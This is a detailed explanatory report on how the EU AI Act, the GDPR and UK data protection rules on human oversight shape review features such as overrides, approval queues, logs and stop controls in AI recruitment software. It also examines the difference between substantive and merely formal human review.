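# Legal human-oversight mandates and the review features they produce in AI products

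## What are human-oversight mandates, and what is a review feature?

A human-oversight mandate is a legal rule that puts a person between an AI system and a decision with serious consequences for someone, such as a job offer, a loan or a diagnosis. Some of these rules require a person to take part, while others make it optional but apply lighter requirements when a person does. In both cases, the person needs review features to work with. A review feature is any part of a product that lets someone inspect, question, change, approve, stop or trace its output.

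An employer might advertise a graduate scheme and receive more applications than its staff can read. It uses software that scores the applicants and lists them from best fit to worst. A recruiter opens the list, scrolls to somebody near the bottom and clicks "reject". The software cannot reject anyone without that click. The company that developed the software is the vendor ("provider" in the EU AI Act), and the employer that uses it is the deployer. The score and rank are the system's output, and the recruiter's rejection is the decision.

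When a recruiter formally makes a decision, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looks at what led up to it. In one use case from *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies*, hiring managers interview the top-ranked applicants, then manually reject the rest without considering every application. The ICO treats those rejections as automated decisions, just like the scripted emails that the same tool sends to everyone below its pass mark. The quality of review can also differ between two candidates on the same list. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts a successful candidate, whose score, profile and responses a manager weighs up, with another whom a manager rejects with a click because of a low score.

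The number of applications explains much of this. In an example from the ICO's *Key findings*, about 10,000 people apply for 100 roles. At two minutes per application, one recruiter would need about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to read them all. Employers buy ranking tools largely to avoid that work.

### The main review features

Recruitment products already contain most of the features that oversight rules call for.

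- A display of sources and inputs shows what an output rests on. Greenhouse's *Operational readiness guide* describes Talent Matching, a feature of the company's recruiting software, in which the recruiter sees a match score, highlights from the résumé, and a breakdown of the skills, experience and criteria behind the score. Ashby, another recruiting-software vendor, shows citations beside the AI output.
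- A warning of missing data marks a case that the system could not assess properly. Greenhouse labels a candidate "Needs manual review" if the software cannot read the résumé or the candidate has opted out of AI processing. Poor data can deserve a warning too. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, sketch a video-interview tool that alerts the hiring manager to bad audio and transcription errors, which can drag down an applicant's score, especially if English is not the applicant's first language.
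- An approval queue is a list of cases waiting for a person. Hirona's *Recruiter sign-off* page describes an AI agent that sends a candidate to the recruiter's queue when, for instance, an interview score falls between 50 and 69, with the reason already filled in. Such triggers also settle which errors a person is likely to meet: an applicant whom the agent wrongly scores at 30 does not set off that one.
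- An override with a reason lets the user depart from the output and record why. Hirona's recruiter sees one prominent button, which matches the agent's recommendation, and fainter buttons for doing something else. The product logs the reason for every override.
- A second sign-off holds an action back until another person has confirmed it. Under the AI Act's oversight article, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, at least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses can escape this where the law considers it disproportionate.
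- A stop control brings the whole system to a halt in a safe state. The person reviewing individual cases may not have one. In the hiring example that Gaube and colleagues work through, technicians and compliance officers can stop the evaluation software, while the hiring manager can only ignore its score and assess the applicant independently.
- An activity log records who did what, and when. Greenhouse also lets employers export a packet showing the match category and reasoning at the moment when a recruiter advanced or rejected the candidate.

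Unlike the other features, the log does nothing for the applicant at the moment of rejection. An auditor, a court, or the applicant seeking an explanation reads it later.

A feature's presence is also weak evidence of how people use it. Greenhouse lets each customer decide when recruiters may override a score, what they must write down and what training they get. Ashby groups similar applications into batches and presents this as an efficient way to handle a large volume. One use it lists is to "verify and reject" candidates who meet few or none of the criteria. A recruiter working through that batch could check each citation on screen, but the task's name already includes the decision to reject.

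### Two ways the law creates demand

An oversight duty requires a vendor or deployer to provide for human oversight. The main example is Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems are those in the categories to which the Act attaches its strictest product duties, and recruitment is one of those categories. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives the example of a ranking tool whose users keep full discretion to review, override or supplement its recommendations. The Commission classes the tool as high-risk even though users have this discretion, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. These classifications come from guidance that the Commission issued in draft, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk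 AI*.

Under a human-review exemption, a product or decision escapes stricter regulation because somebody reviews it or is able to. UK data protection law has such an exemption. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (ADM is automated decision-making), the special rules apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and there is no meaningful human involvement. If an employer adds meaningful human involvement, none of these rules apply.

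The same "approve" button can serve both kinds of rule, but the incentives differ. A vendor under an oversight duty has to satisfy an authority that it built suitable oversight into the product, so it has an incentive to produce evidence of design, such as specifications, instructions, test results and a working override. The word "effectively" in Article 14 sets a higher standard, but a vendor can document a button far more easily than it can prove that recruiters in a customer's office press it at the right moments.

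An exemption gives an employer no incentive to do more review than it requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that thirty seconds per applicant would satisfy the regulator and five minutes would catch most of the tool's mistakes. Across 10,000 applications, the longer review would take 750 more hours of staff time and bring no further legal relief. The employer may still have other reasons to do it, such as hiring better people.

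Employers can also misjudge where the threshold lies. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, which draws on conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Some had assumed that their tools only supported human decisions, so they had not put in place the specific safeguards that the law requires for automated ones, though many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision. The ICO found that the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement was sharpest at the point of rejection. The employers volunteered and the exercise was not an audit, so it can't reliably show how common the problem is. It does show that an exemption can fail without bad faith. If an employer wrongly believes that a person is deciding, the applicant gets neither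 a real review nor the full protection the law requires when there isn't one.

The UK rules have diverged from the EU rules they were based on. Their outright restrictions now cover only automated decisions that use specially protected categories of personal data, and other significant automated decisions are lawful with safeguards. Both systems still leave open what counts as meaningful human involvement.

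### Substantive and formal review

A recruiter who has every feature on the list and wants to do the job well may still approve a bad ranking. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated tool, either by following a wrong suggestion or by missing a problem the tool did not flag. The recruiter might reject a good applicant because the tool ranked her 214th, or invite one ranked third without noticing that he lacks a required licence, because no warning appeared. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, cite an older description of people using the automated result as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also describe the opposite error, in which people trust a system too little and override correct outputs. A high override rate, meaning the share of outputs that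 reviewers change or reject, therefore does not prove that the review is good.

In a substantive review, the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and does change it when the system is wrong. A formal review is a human step that exists on paper or on screen but rarely affects the outcome, even when the system is wrong. Five tests, applied here to the recruiter, distinguish the two.

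| Test | Substantive review | Formal review |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The recruiter sees the application, the basis of the score and any gaps in the data | The recruiter sees a name, a rank and a button |
| Time | The workload leaves room to read the application | The daily target leaves a few seconds for each person |
| Competence | The recruiter can judge fit without the score and knows where the tool tends to fail | The recruiter knows how to operate the screen |
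| Authority | The recruiter can advance a low-ranked applicant, and the employer acts on it | Overrides need special permission, or nobody acts on them |
| Effect on wrong outputs | Good applicants whom the tool ranked too low get through | They stay rejected |

Regulators already use parts of this list. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the AI Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. The ICO expects reviewers to have the discretion to change the decision and the training to disagree with the tool, and not to give disproportionate weight to its recommendation.

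Research on when oversight reduces risk reaches a similar conclusion. Sterz and colleagues argue that the overseer needs four things: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive through dull work), and fitting intentions. The requirement for causal power rules out what they call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's input by default.

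The table has no row for intentions. A recruiter might have the information, time, skill and authority to review a ranking properly, but only want to clear the queue. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can encourage this by rewarding quick acceptance of AI outputs. The test of effect detects the problem whatever its cause, because the wrong rejections still stand. It is also by far the hardest test to apply. An employer can check workloads, training records and permissions in advance, but to measure effect it has to know which outputs were wrong, and rejected applicants never get the chance to show that the ranking was mistaken.

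A reviewer who agrees with the system is not necessarily reviewing only as a formality. If the tool ranked fifty people correctly, a careful recruiter confirms all fifty rankings, and the log looks the same as a careless recruiter's. A compulsory click doesn't show whether the recruiter used judgment either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person whose input the process requires from a person who stands outside a self-running process and can redirect it. It compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. On this account, someone who must approve every decision and does so without judgment is a gate but not an overseer. A supervisor who never touches most cases, but has the preparation and the means to step in, may protect applicants better. In hiring, the same recruiter often has to oversee the process while also being a working part of it.

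### Three legal regimes

The EU AI Act places oversight duties on the vendors of high-risk systems, mainly through Article 14, and on the deployers that use them. The Act is in force, but these duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

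Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement, when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It has applied since May 2018. It binds the organisation that makes the decision, usually the deployer, so it affects most vendors indirectly, through what their customers need from a product.

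A 2016 US statute exempts clinical software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it meets certain conditions. One of these, Criterion 4, requires the developer to intend the software to let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations. This condition is in force.

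## What does the EU AI Act require vendors to build and record?

The AI Act treats a high-risk system as a product, much as other EU laws treat lifts and toys, and the vendor must meet requirements before selling it. According to *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft quality-management standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, the system must comply when the vendor places it on the market or puts it into service.

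Human oversight fits this model awkwardly because it happens after delivery, in the customer's office. A manufacturer can test a lift's brakes beforehand, but a software vendor can't test whether a recruiter will read an application properly two years later. The Act therefore requires the vendor to build a system that people can oversee and to explain how to oversee it, while the deployer must supply the people.

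### Dividing the work between vendor and deployer

The first paragraph of Article 14 requires vendors to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to include "appropriate human-machine interface tools" in the design. The interface is whatever the user sees and operates, which for recruitment software means the screen, so a manual alone would rarely meet the requirement.

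Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the vendor has met the Act's other requirements. With a ranking tool, the obvious risk is discrimination. The paragraph covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. A vendor may sell its ranked list as an aid to reading applications, but it can easily foresee that a recruiter with 10,000 applications will reject the bottom half unread. On this wording, the vendor can't treat that as only the customer's problem.

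Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The vendor can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In either case, it has to work out the measures before the sale. For example, the vendor of a ranking tool could make it block a rejection until the recruiter has opened the application, or could call for the deployer to have a second recruiter reread fifty rejected applications every week.

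The vendor passes on the second type in the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. These must describe the system's accuracy and known limits, the circumstances in which it may create risks, the oversight measures, and how to collect and interpret its logs. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from a German electrotechnical association, adds that the coming European standard should also have vendors state what competence overseers need.

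The instructions have legal weight for the customer because Article 26 obliges deployers to use the system in accordance with them. A vendor can easily write, "Recruiters should read every application in full before rejecting it," but following that instruction would take an employer with 10,000 applicants weeks. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the vendor's measures, so the employer can decide who reads the applications and when. It is less clear that the employer can decide to read only half of them.

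Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system and inform applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. It must also choose competent overseers and give them authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that many teams point to an organisation chart as proof of this last duty. It lists what would count as evidence instead: a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, the trigger for intervening, the route for escalating a problem, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

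Article 14 covers the information a recruiter needs for a substantive review, and Article 26 covers the competence and authority. Neither mentions the time a review needs, whether as a maximum caseload or a minimum number of minutes. A regulator could read "necessary support" in Article 26 as including enough time, and that seems the natural reading, but an employer that gives a well-trained recruiter 800 applications a day does not exceed any numerical limit in either article.

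### The five abilities, applied to a tool that ranks applicants

The fourth paragraph of Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to a list of features. The vendor must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act doesn't specify screen designs. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests measures for each of the five in a non-binding guide, using an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid as examples.

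Suppose that the recruiter's ranking tool scores every job application from 0 to 100.

**Understanding and monitoring the system (a).** The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and to monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. Vendors explain the system mainly in the instructions for use. These might tell a recruiter that the vendor tested the tool on English-language résumés for office jobs, and that it tends to score applicants with career breaks too low. A monitoring screen could show whether average scores have suddenly dropped, or how many files the software failed to read. A bare-minimum version is one line in a manual, "the system may produce inaccurate results", plus an email address for support, which would leave the recruiter knowing that errors exist but not where to look for them. AESIA recommends giving different users the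 same information in different forms. In its social-aid example, the officials who grant the aid see in plain language how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families get similar results, and the technicians get a technical version.

**Remaining aware of automation bias (b).** The simplest way to support this ability is a banner under each score that reads "AI can make mistakes. Please use your own judgment." This might comply, since the Act only requires that people be able to "remain aware" of the bias. VDE's summary of Article 14 goes beyond that wording by listing the "prevention of automation bias" among the things that oversight must ensure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes the vendor's duty as enabling awareness and examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for the bias between vendors and deployers. In recruiting, for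 example, the employer sets the daily target that tempts people to ignore the vendor's banner.

AESIA proposes a more demanding feature, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether the user notices. In its insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. A recruitment version might give an excellent applicant a score of 20. The vendor supplies the mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training, then analyses how people responded. AESIA confines it to test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This restriction is sensible, but it weakens the test, because a recruiter who knows she is in a training session will probably look harder than she does during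 normal work.

**Interpreting the output (c).** A score of 38 could mean that the applicant has a 38% chance of succeeding in the job, that she ranks above 38% of the other applicants, or that her résumé contains 38% of the listed skills. A recruiter who doesn't know which is meant can't interpret the score. The most basic screen shows only a coloured label, "low match", without explaining what the software matched. A better screen would define the scale and show which parts of the application raised or lowered the score. AESIA also recommends counterfactuals, which state what would have changed the output, such as "With one more year of payroll experience, this application would have scored 61." Counterfactuals can also reveal bad reasons for a score. If using the word "stakeholder" would have raised the score to 61, the recruiter has grounds to ignore the score.

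**Declining to use the system, or going against it (d).** The overseer must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In a ranking tool, these are separate functions. Not using it could mean opening an application with the score hidden. A recruiter who disregards the score sees it but decides on other grounds. An override moves the applicant up the list, and a reversal undoes something that has already happened, such as a rejection. Reversal is the hardest to build because a rejection email can't be recalled once sent, so a vendor could hold rejections for 48 hours before sending them.

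The least a vendor could build to satisfy Article 14(4)(d) is an "advance anyway" option two clicks away in a menu, with a compulsory text box, while agreeing with the software takes one click. Article 14 does not require disagreeing to be as easy as agreeing, so Hirona's screen, which makes agreement the prominent choice, would comply on a literal reading.

For this ability, AESIA gives advice about the review procedure around the screen. It distinguishes a human in the loop, who validates each action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who checks afterwards and can reverse it. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, "even if the volume of actions is high", and advises against a human on the loop because some harm is difficult to undo. But AESIA acknowledges in the same passage that a person often can't intervene in every action when there are a great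 many. The guide doesn't explain how an employer with 10,000 applications should handle this, and if the employer follows the advice without hiring anyone, its reviewers will end up validating each application very quickly.

**Intervening or stopping the system (e).** The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. The vendor of a ranking tool first has to decide what "safe" means. If the software halts after scoring half of the applications, the unscored half may sit at the bottom of the list, where the recruiter is least likely to look. A safe state might restore the order in which the applications arrived and hold every outgoing rejection. The minimum is an administrator setting that turns scoring off and leaves the half-finished list in place. AESIA wants an immediate way to deactivate the system, and mentions a continuity plan that lets the employer's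 process recover.

All five are abilities that the vendor has to give the recruiter, who must be able to understand, question, override and stop the tool. The vendor is not in breach if the recruiter never uses them. The main safeguard against the abilities going unused is the word "effectively" in the first paragraph.

### The two-person check for biometric identification

The last paragraph of Article 14 differs in that it requires people to act. Two people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before the deployer acts on it. Such a system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data, such as faces, with a database. The requirement applies only to these systems. A phone that checks its owner's face against one stored image performs biometric verification, which the Act defines separately.

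The important word for the designer is "separately." If the second officer opens the case and sees a green tick beside a colleague's name, two people may approve the match when perhaps only one has examined it. Requiring two logins is the bare minimum, and a better screen would also hide the first answer until the second reviewer has given one.

The two-person check, the strictest review rule in Article 14, does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the exception can remove the check where a mistake would do the most damage. Legislators presumably had in mind cases like a lone officer at a small border post with no colleague available, but the exception is not limited to small posts.

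Where the law waives the second person, the rest of Article 14 still applies, so one person must still be involved. When police use such systems after the event, for instance to search recorded footage, Article 26 bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They must also document each use in the police file.

### What the log must show

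*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. They must also support the vendor's monitoring of the product after sale and the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

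For most systems, the vendor must work out which events serve these purposes. The article gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, where the log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. It does not require logs to identify the people who verify results in recruitment, credit scoring or any other high-risk use.

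An ordinary log can therefore comply without showing that anyone reviewed anything. The invented entries below follow one applicant through the ranking tool.

| Time | Event | Does Article 12 require the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Version 4.2 of the software gives the application a score of 38 | Almost certainly |
| 09:14:02 | The software fails to read two pages of the résumé | Very probably, as it may reveal a risk |
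| 11:40:10 | A recruiter opens the application | Not by name |
| 11:40:14 | The recruiter rejects the applicant | Not by name |

The first two rows show how the software behaved, and only the last two show that the recruiter spent four seconds on an application that was missing two pages.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading. It contends that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. The paper proposes also recording changes of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, oversight checkpoints, and who owned the final decision. Its examples are a synthetic hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong advice from an airline's chatbot.

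The argument has some support in Article 12, which requires logging of events relevant to risk. An employer whose recruiters have stopped reading applications surely has a riskier system than one whose recruiters still do. But if the general rule already required a record of who reviewed each output, the legislature would have had little reason to add that requirement for biometric systems. CEN-CENELEC seems to have read the Act the same way. In its draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the heading "Natural persons involved in review" appears only in the part on biometric identification.

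The vendor may still log some human actions for its own purposes. If recruiters keep overriding low scores for nurses, for example, that is an early sign that the model handles nursing applications badly, which is the kind of problem monitoring after sale is meant to find. But a log of overrides is an incomplete record of review because it omits the cases in which the recruiter agreed with the score.

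Non-binding advice goes further than the article. AESIA recommends that the system record both the action it proposed and the action the responsible person finally took. *Record keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, suggests logging changes that users make and significant user actions. An auditor could calculate an override rate from AESIA's two entries, but would still need the opening and closing times to tell how long anyone had looked. Vendors have a legitimate reason to hesitate, because a log with that much detail is also a minute-by-minute record of an employee's work, and many employers would use it for other purposes.

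Article 19 requires vendors to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The vendor's duty will often matter more if the vendor hosts the ranking tool on its own servers, and the employer's if the employer runs the software itself. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

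Six months is the minimum retention period, and a vendor that treats it as the norm may delete evidence before anyone asks for it. For example, a job applicant rejected in January might learn in September that others with her background were also rejected, but by then the employer may no longer have her score.

### Turning the article into engineering requirements

Article 14 does not specify how large an override button should be or how many planted errors a recruiter should catch. The EU normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that these standards can create a presumption of conformity. A vendor that follows a standard can then rely on it as proof of compliance with the legal requirements it covers.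 A vendor may choose another method, but must then show that the method is good enough.

The main standard for oversight is EN 18229. Earlier descriptions, including AESIA's from December 2025 and VDE's from February 2026, present it as a single document, EN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee has since divided it, and Part 1 now covers only logging.

| Document | Subject | Latest known status |
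|---|---|---|
| EN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft open for comment from May 2026 |
| EN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft |
| EN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft published in August 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, at international level | Final draft by June 2026 |
| AESIA's guide | Measures for Article 14 | Published, not binding |

Part 3 matters most for review features. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) breaks Article 14 down into smaller engineering problems. It lists separate clauses for "disregard", "override", "reverse" and the transition to a safe state, which suggests that a single all-purpose button will not be enough. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. Clauses on "overload and conflict"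 and on the time available to react may begin to fill the gap that the Act leaves on reviewers' time.

The draft also sorts oversight into three categories: continuous monitoring, intervention when an alert goes off, and retrospective review. Retrospective review is hard to reconcile with AESIA's preference for having a person validate each action beforehand. For a tool that ranks job applicants, one vendor might build a queue in which the recruiter approves every rejection, while another might let the employer audit a sample of rejections at the end of the week. The audit could well catch more mistakes if the auditor has time to read the sample properly, but only after the applicants had received their rejection emails.

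The draft is more specific about biometric systems. It has clauses on technically preventing the system from releasing an unreviewed identification, and on the reviewers' independence and competence. The Act's firmest rules on review also concern biometrics.

Two standards cover logging. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, and the European standard, EN 18229, connects it to the AI Act. Part 1 of EN 18229 lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the references that vendors need in order to apply it. Smith noted in June 2026 that neither standard was final.

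To speed up the process, CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they may skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry has a positive result. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. Vendors would get a usable text sooner, but if an expert spots a weakness in the clause on automation bias, the two bodies might publish the clause anyway and correct it in a later edition.

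The European Commission has published less on human oversight than on other subjects. Its *AI Act* overview presents guidelines on prohibited practices and on the definition of an AI system, and its draft guidelines on high-risk systems help vendors determine whether Article 14 applies. None of these explains how to design an override. For human oversight, the Commission's *General FAQ* points to harmonised standards that are still in development.

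That leaves AESIA's guide as the most detailed official advice of the group, but it is not binding, in Spain or elsewhere. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies and authorities tried out the rules together, and AESIA plans to revise it as the standards develop. The guide ends with a list of 32 documents for vendors and deployers to prepare, mostly manuals, requirements and governance procedures. The list mentions the forced error mode as a function that the vendor's manuals should describe, but it does not include the results, so a company could prepare all 32 documents without recording how many planted errors its staff missed.

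### Does "appropriate and proportionate" leave the standard open?

Article 14 requires vendors to provide the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", which arguably weakens the requirement considerably. A company that sells a cheap ranking tool to small employers might decide that a counterfactual explanation and a monitoring screen would both be disproportionate, and provide only a banner and a menu option. The vendor also makes the first judgment itself, because the Act lets vendors of recruitment tools carry out their own conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a system meets the requirements, without an outside body. An authority may or may not review the file later.

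The usual defence of this latitude is that a product rule for many sectors needs it. Article 14 applies to insulin pumps, exam scoring, border checks and credit scores. A stop button that works within a second could be vital for a machine but nearly pointless for a list of applicants that a recruiter will read tomorrow. EU product law generally defines the results to be attained or the hazards to be dealt with, without specifying the technical solutions. The draft quality-management standard repeats this principle in its definition of an "essential requirement". Article 14 is also quite detailed compared with some other countries' rules. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

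The defence is convincing for the choice of means, since a law that covers both hospitals and banks shouldn't prescribe one screen design, but it is less convincing for the result. A law on lifts can leave the type of brake open because everybody agrees on what the brake must do, and an inspector can check it with a weight and a stopwatch. There is no comparable test for "effectively", and according to the same paper, traditional compliance testing can't easily handle such a requirement. If the result is as vague as the means, vendors have no firm standard for judging whether their measures are proportionate.

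Still, the phrase gives vendors less freedom than it appears to, because it qualifies the five abilities in the fourth paragraph but not the first paragraph's duty to make effective oversight possible. A vendor that cuts features until nobody could realistically catch an error has failed to meet that duty, even if each cut looked reasonable on its own. Vendors may also have to do more to be proportionate, since the third paragraph ties the measures to the risks and the context. A tool that thousands of employers use to reject job applicants poses a serious risk even if a licence costs very little.

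So the bare-minimum ranking tool described above is open to challenge, though it isn't clearly unlawful. How vulnerable it is will depend mostly on the final text of EN 18229-3. The Act's open wording will matter much less if the clause on testing for automation bias requires vendors to test the tool with real recruiters and count the errors they miss. If the clause accepts a description of the warning banner instead, the objection will still apply.

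### When the duties start, and what that means for products on sale now

Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first date by sixteen months to 2 December 2027 and the second by twelve months to 2 August 2028. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

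The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements, including those on logging and human oversight, for products whose own sector rules already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this affects. A manufacturer planning a 2028 device may therefore have to design its oversight features before it knows exactly which rules will apply.

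A vendor that sells a ranking tool today without an override, a log or instructions about its limits does not break Articles 12 to 14, because they do not apply yet. Other laws, especially data protection law, may still apply to the vendor or its customers. If a vendor advertises "AI Act compliant" oversight in December 2026, it is describing its own interpretation of the Act. No authority can yet enforce these duties against it, and the standard that would lend the claim some support is still a draft.

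The delay also affects which products will ever have to comply. Under Article 111, if a vendor places a system on the market before the duties start, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A vendor could launch a ranking tool in the autumn of 2027, leave the design largely unchanged, and keep selling it with a weak override. But few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, and it is hard to say in advance how big an update must be to count as significant.

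Customers may press vendors to comply before the authorities do. An employer that signs a three-year contract in December 2026 will still be using the software two years after the recruitment duties begin, so it has good reason to ask now whether the vendor will supply the instructions, controls and logs, and to get the answer written into the contract.

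## How do the GDPR's limits on automated decisions put people into the process?

Unlike the AI Act's oversight duties, Article 22 of the GDPR already binds vendors' customers. It doesn't list product features, but its limits on solely automated decisions leave an organisation two options, both of which create work for reviewers. It can have a person take a real part in the decision, or it can automate the decision under an exception and, in most cases, let the affected person ask for human intervention afterwards.

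The duties fall on the controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. The controller is normally the deployer.

### The prohibition, the exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22 sets the three conditions that the UK rules later inherited. According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), there must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or affect the person "similarly significantly". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. For the vaguer second category, the GDPR's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

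Article 22 gives people a "right" not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, and lawyers argued for years about whether people had to invoke that right for it to apply. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, describes a minority of scholars who thought so. On their reading, a lender could refuse applications automatically and have an employee review only the few cases where applicants objected. Most scholars and the regulators read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, and the Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023. Mike points out that the minority reading would have put the burden of objecting on the people least able to do it.

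The GDPR makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

The contract exception can cover loans and jobs, but only if the automated decision is "necessary", which is a demanding condition. EU data protection authorities interpret Article 22 in guidelines known as WP251, which they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, automation isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. They give an example close to the graduate scheme described earlier, in which an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. The exception is much less help to a bank that already employs people to assess loans and just wants to employ fewer of them.

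Relying on consent is also difficult, because consent must be freely given. An applicant has little choice if she must tick a box before the employer will consider her.

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide safeguards, including at least the right of the people affected to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards, and the Court of Justice lists the same three rights as part of the minimum. Decisions based on specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnicity, also need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

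### What makes a human step meaningful

Article 22 and its safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. Whether they apply therefore depends largely on what counts as "meaningful", a word that comes from WP251 and does not appear in the article.

According to the guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in the impact assessment they carry out for risky uses of data.

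A recruiter who rejects someone after four seconds may well have the authority and the competence, but she can't have considered all the relevant data in that time. Neither WP251 nor the AI Act sets a minimum review time, but WP251's duty to consider all the relevant data implies one. That duty also covers data the software didn't use. If the applicant explained a career break in a covering letter that the ranking tool ignored, the recruiter needs to see the letter.

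WP251 is guidance, so a court can depart from it. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and argued that these were human decisions because employees in a specialised risk team had investigated first. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court concluded that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic. Uber had given little information about the employees' qualifications and had not heard the drivers before closing their accounts. In the Ola case, the court required the company to explain automated systems, including one that scored the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

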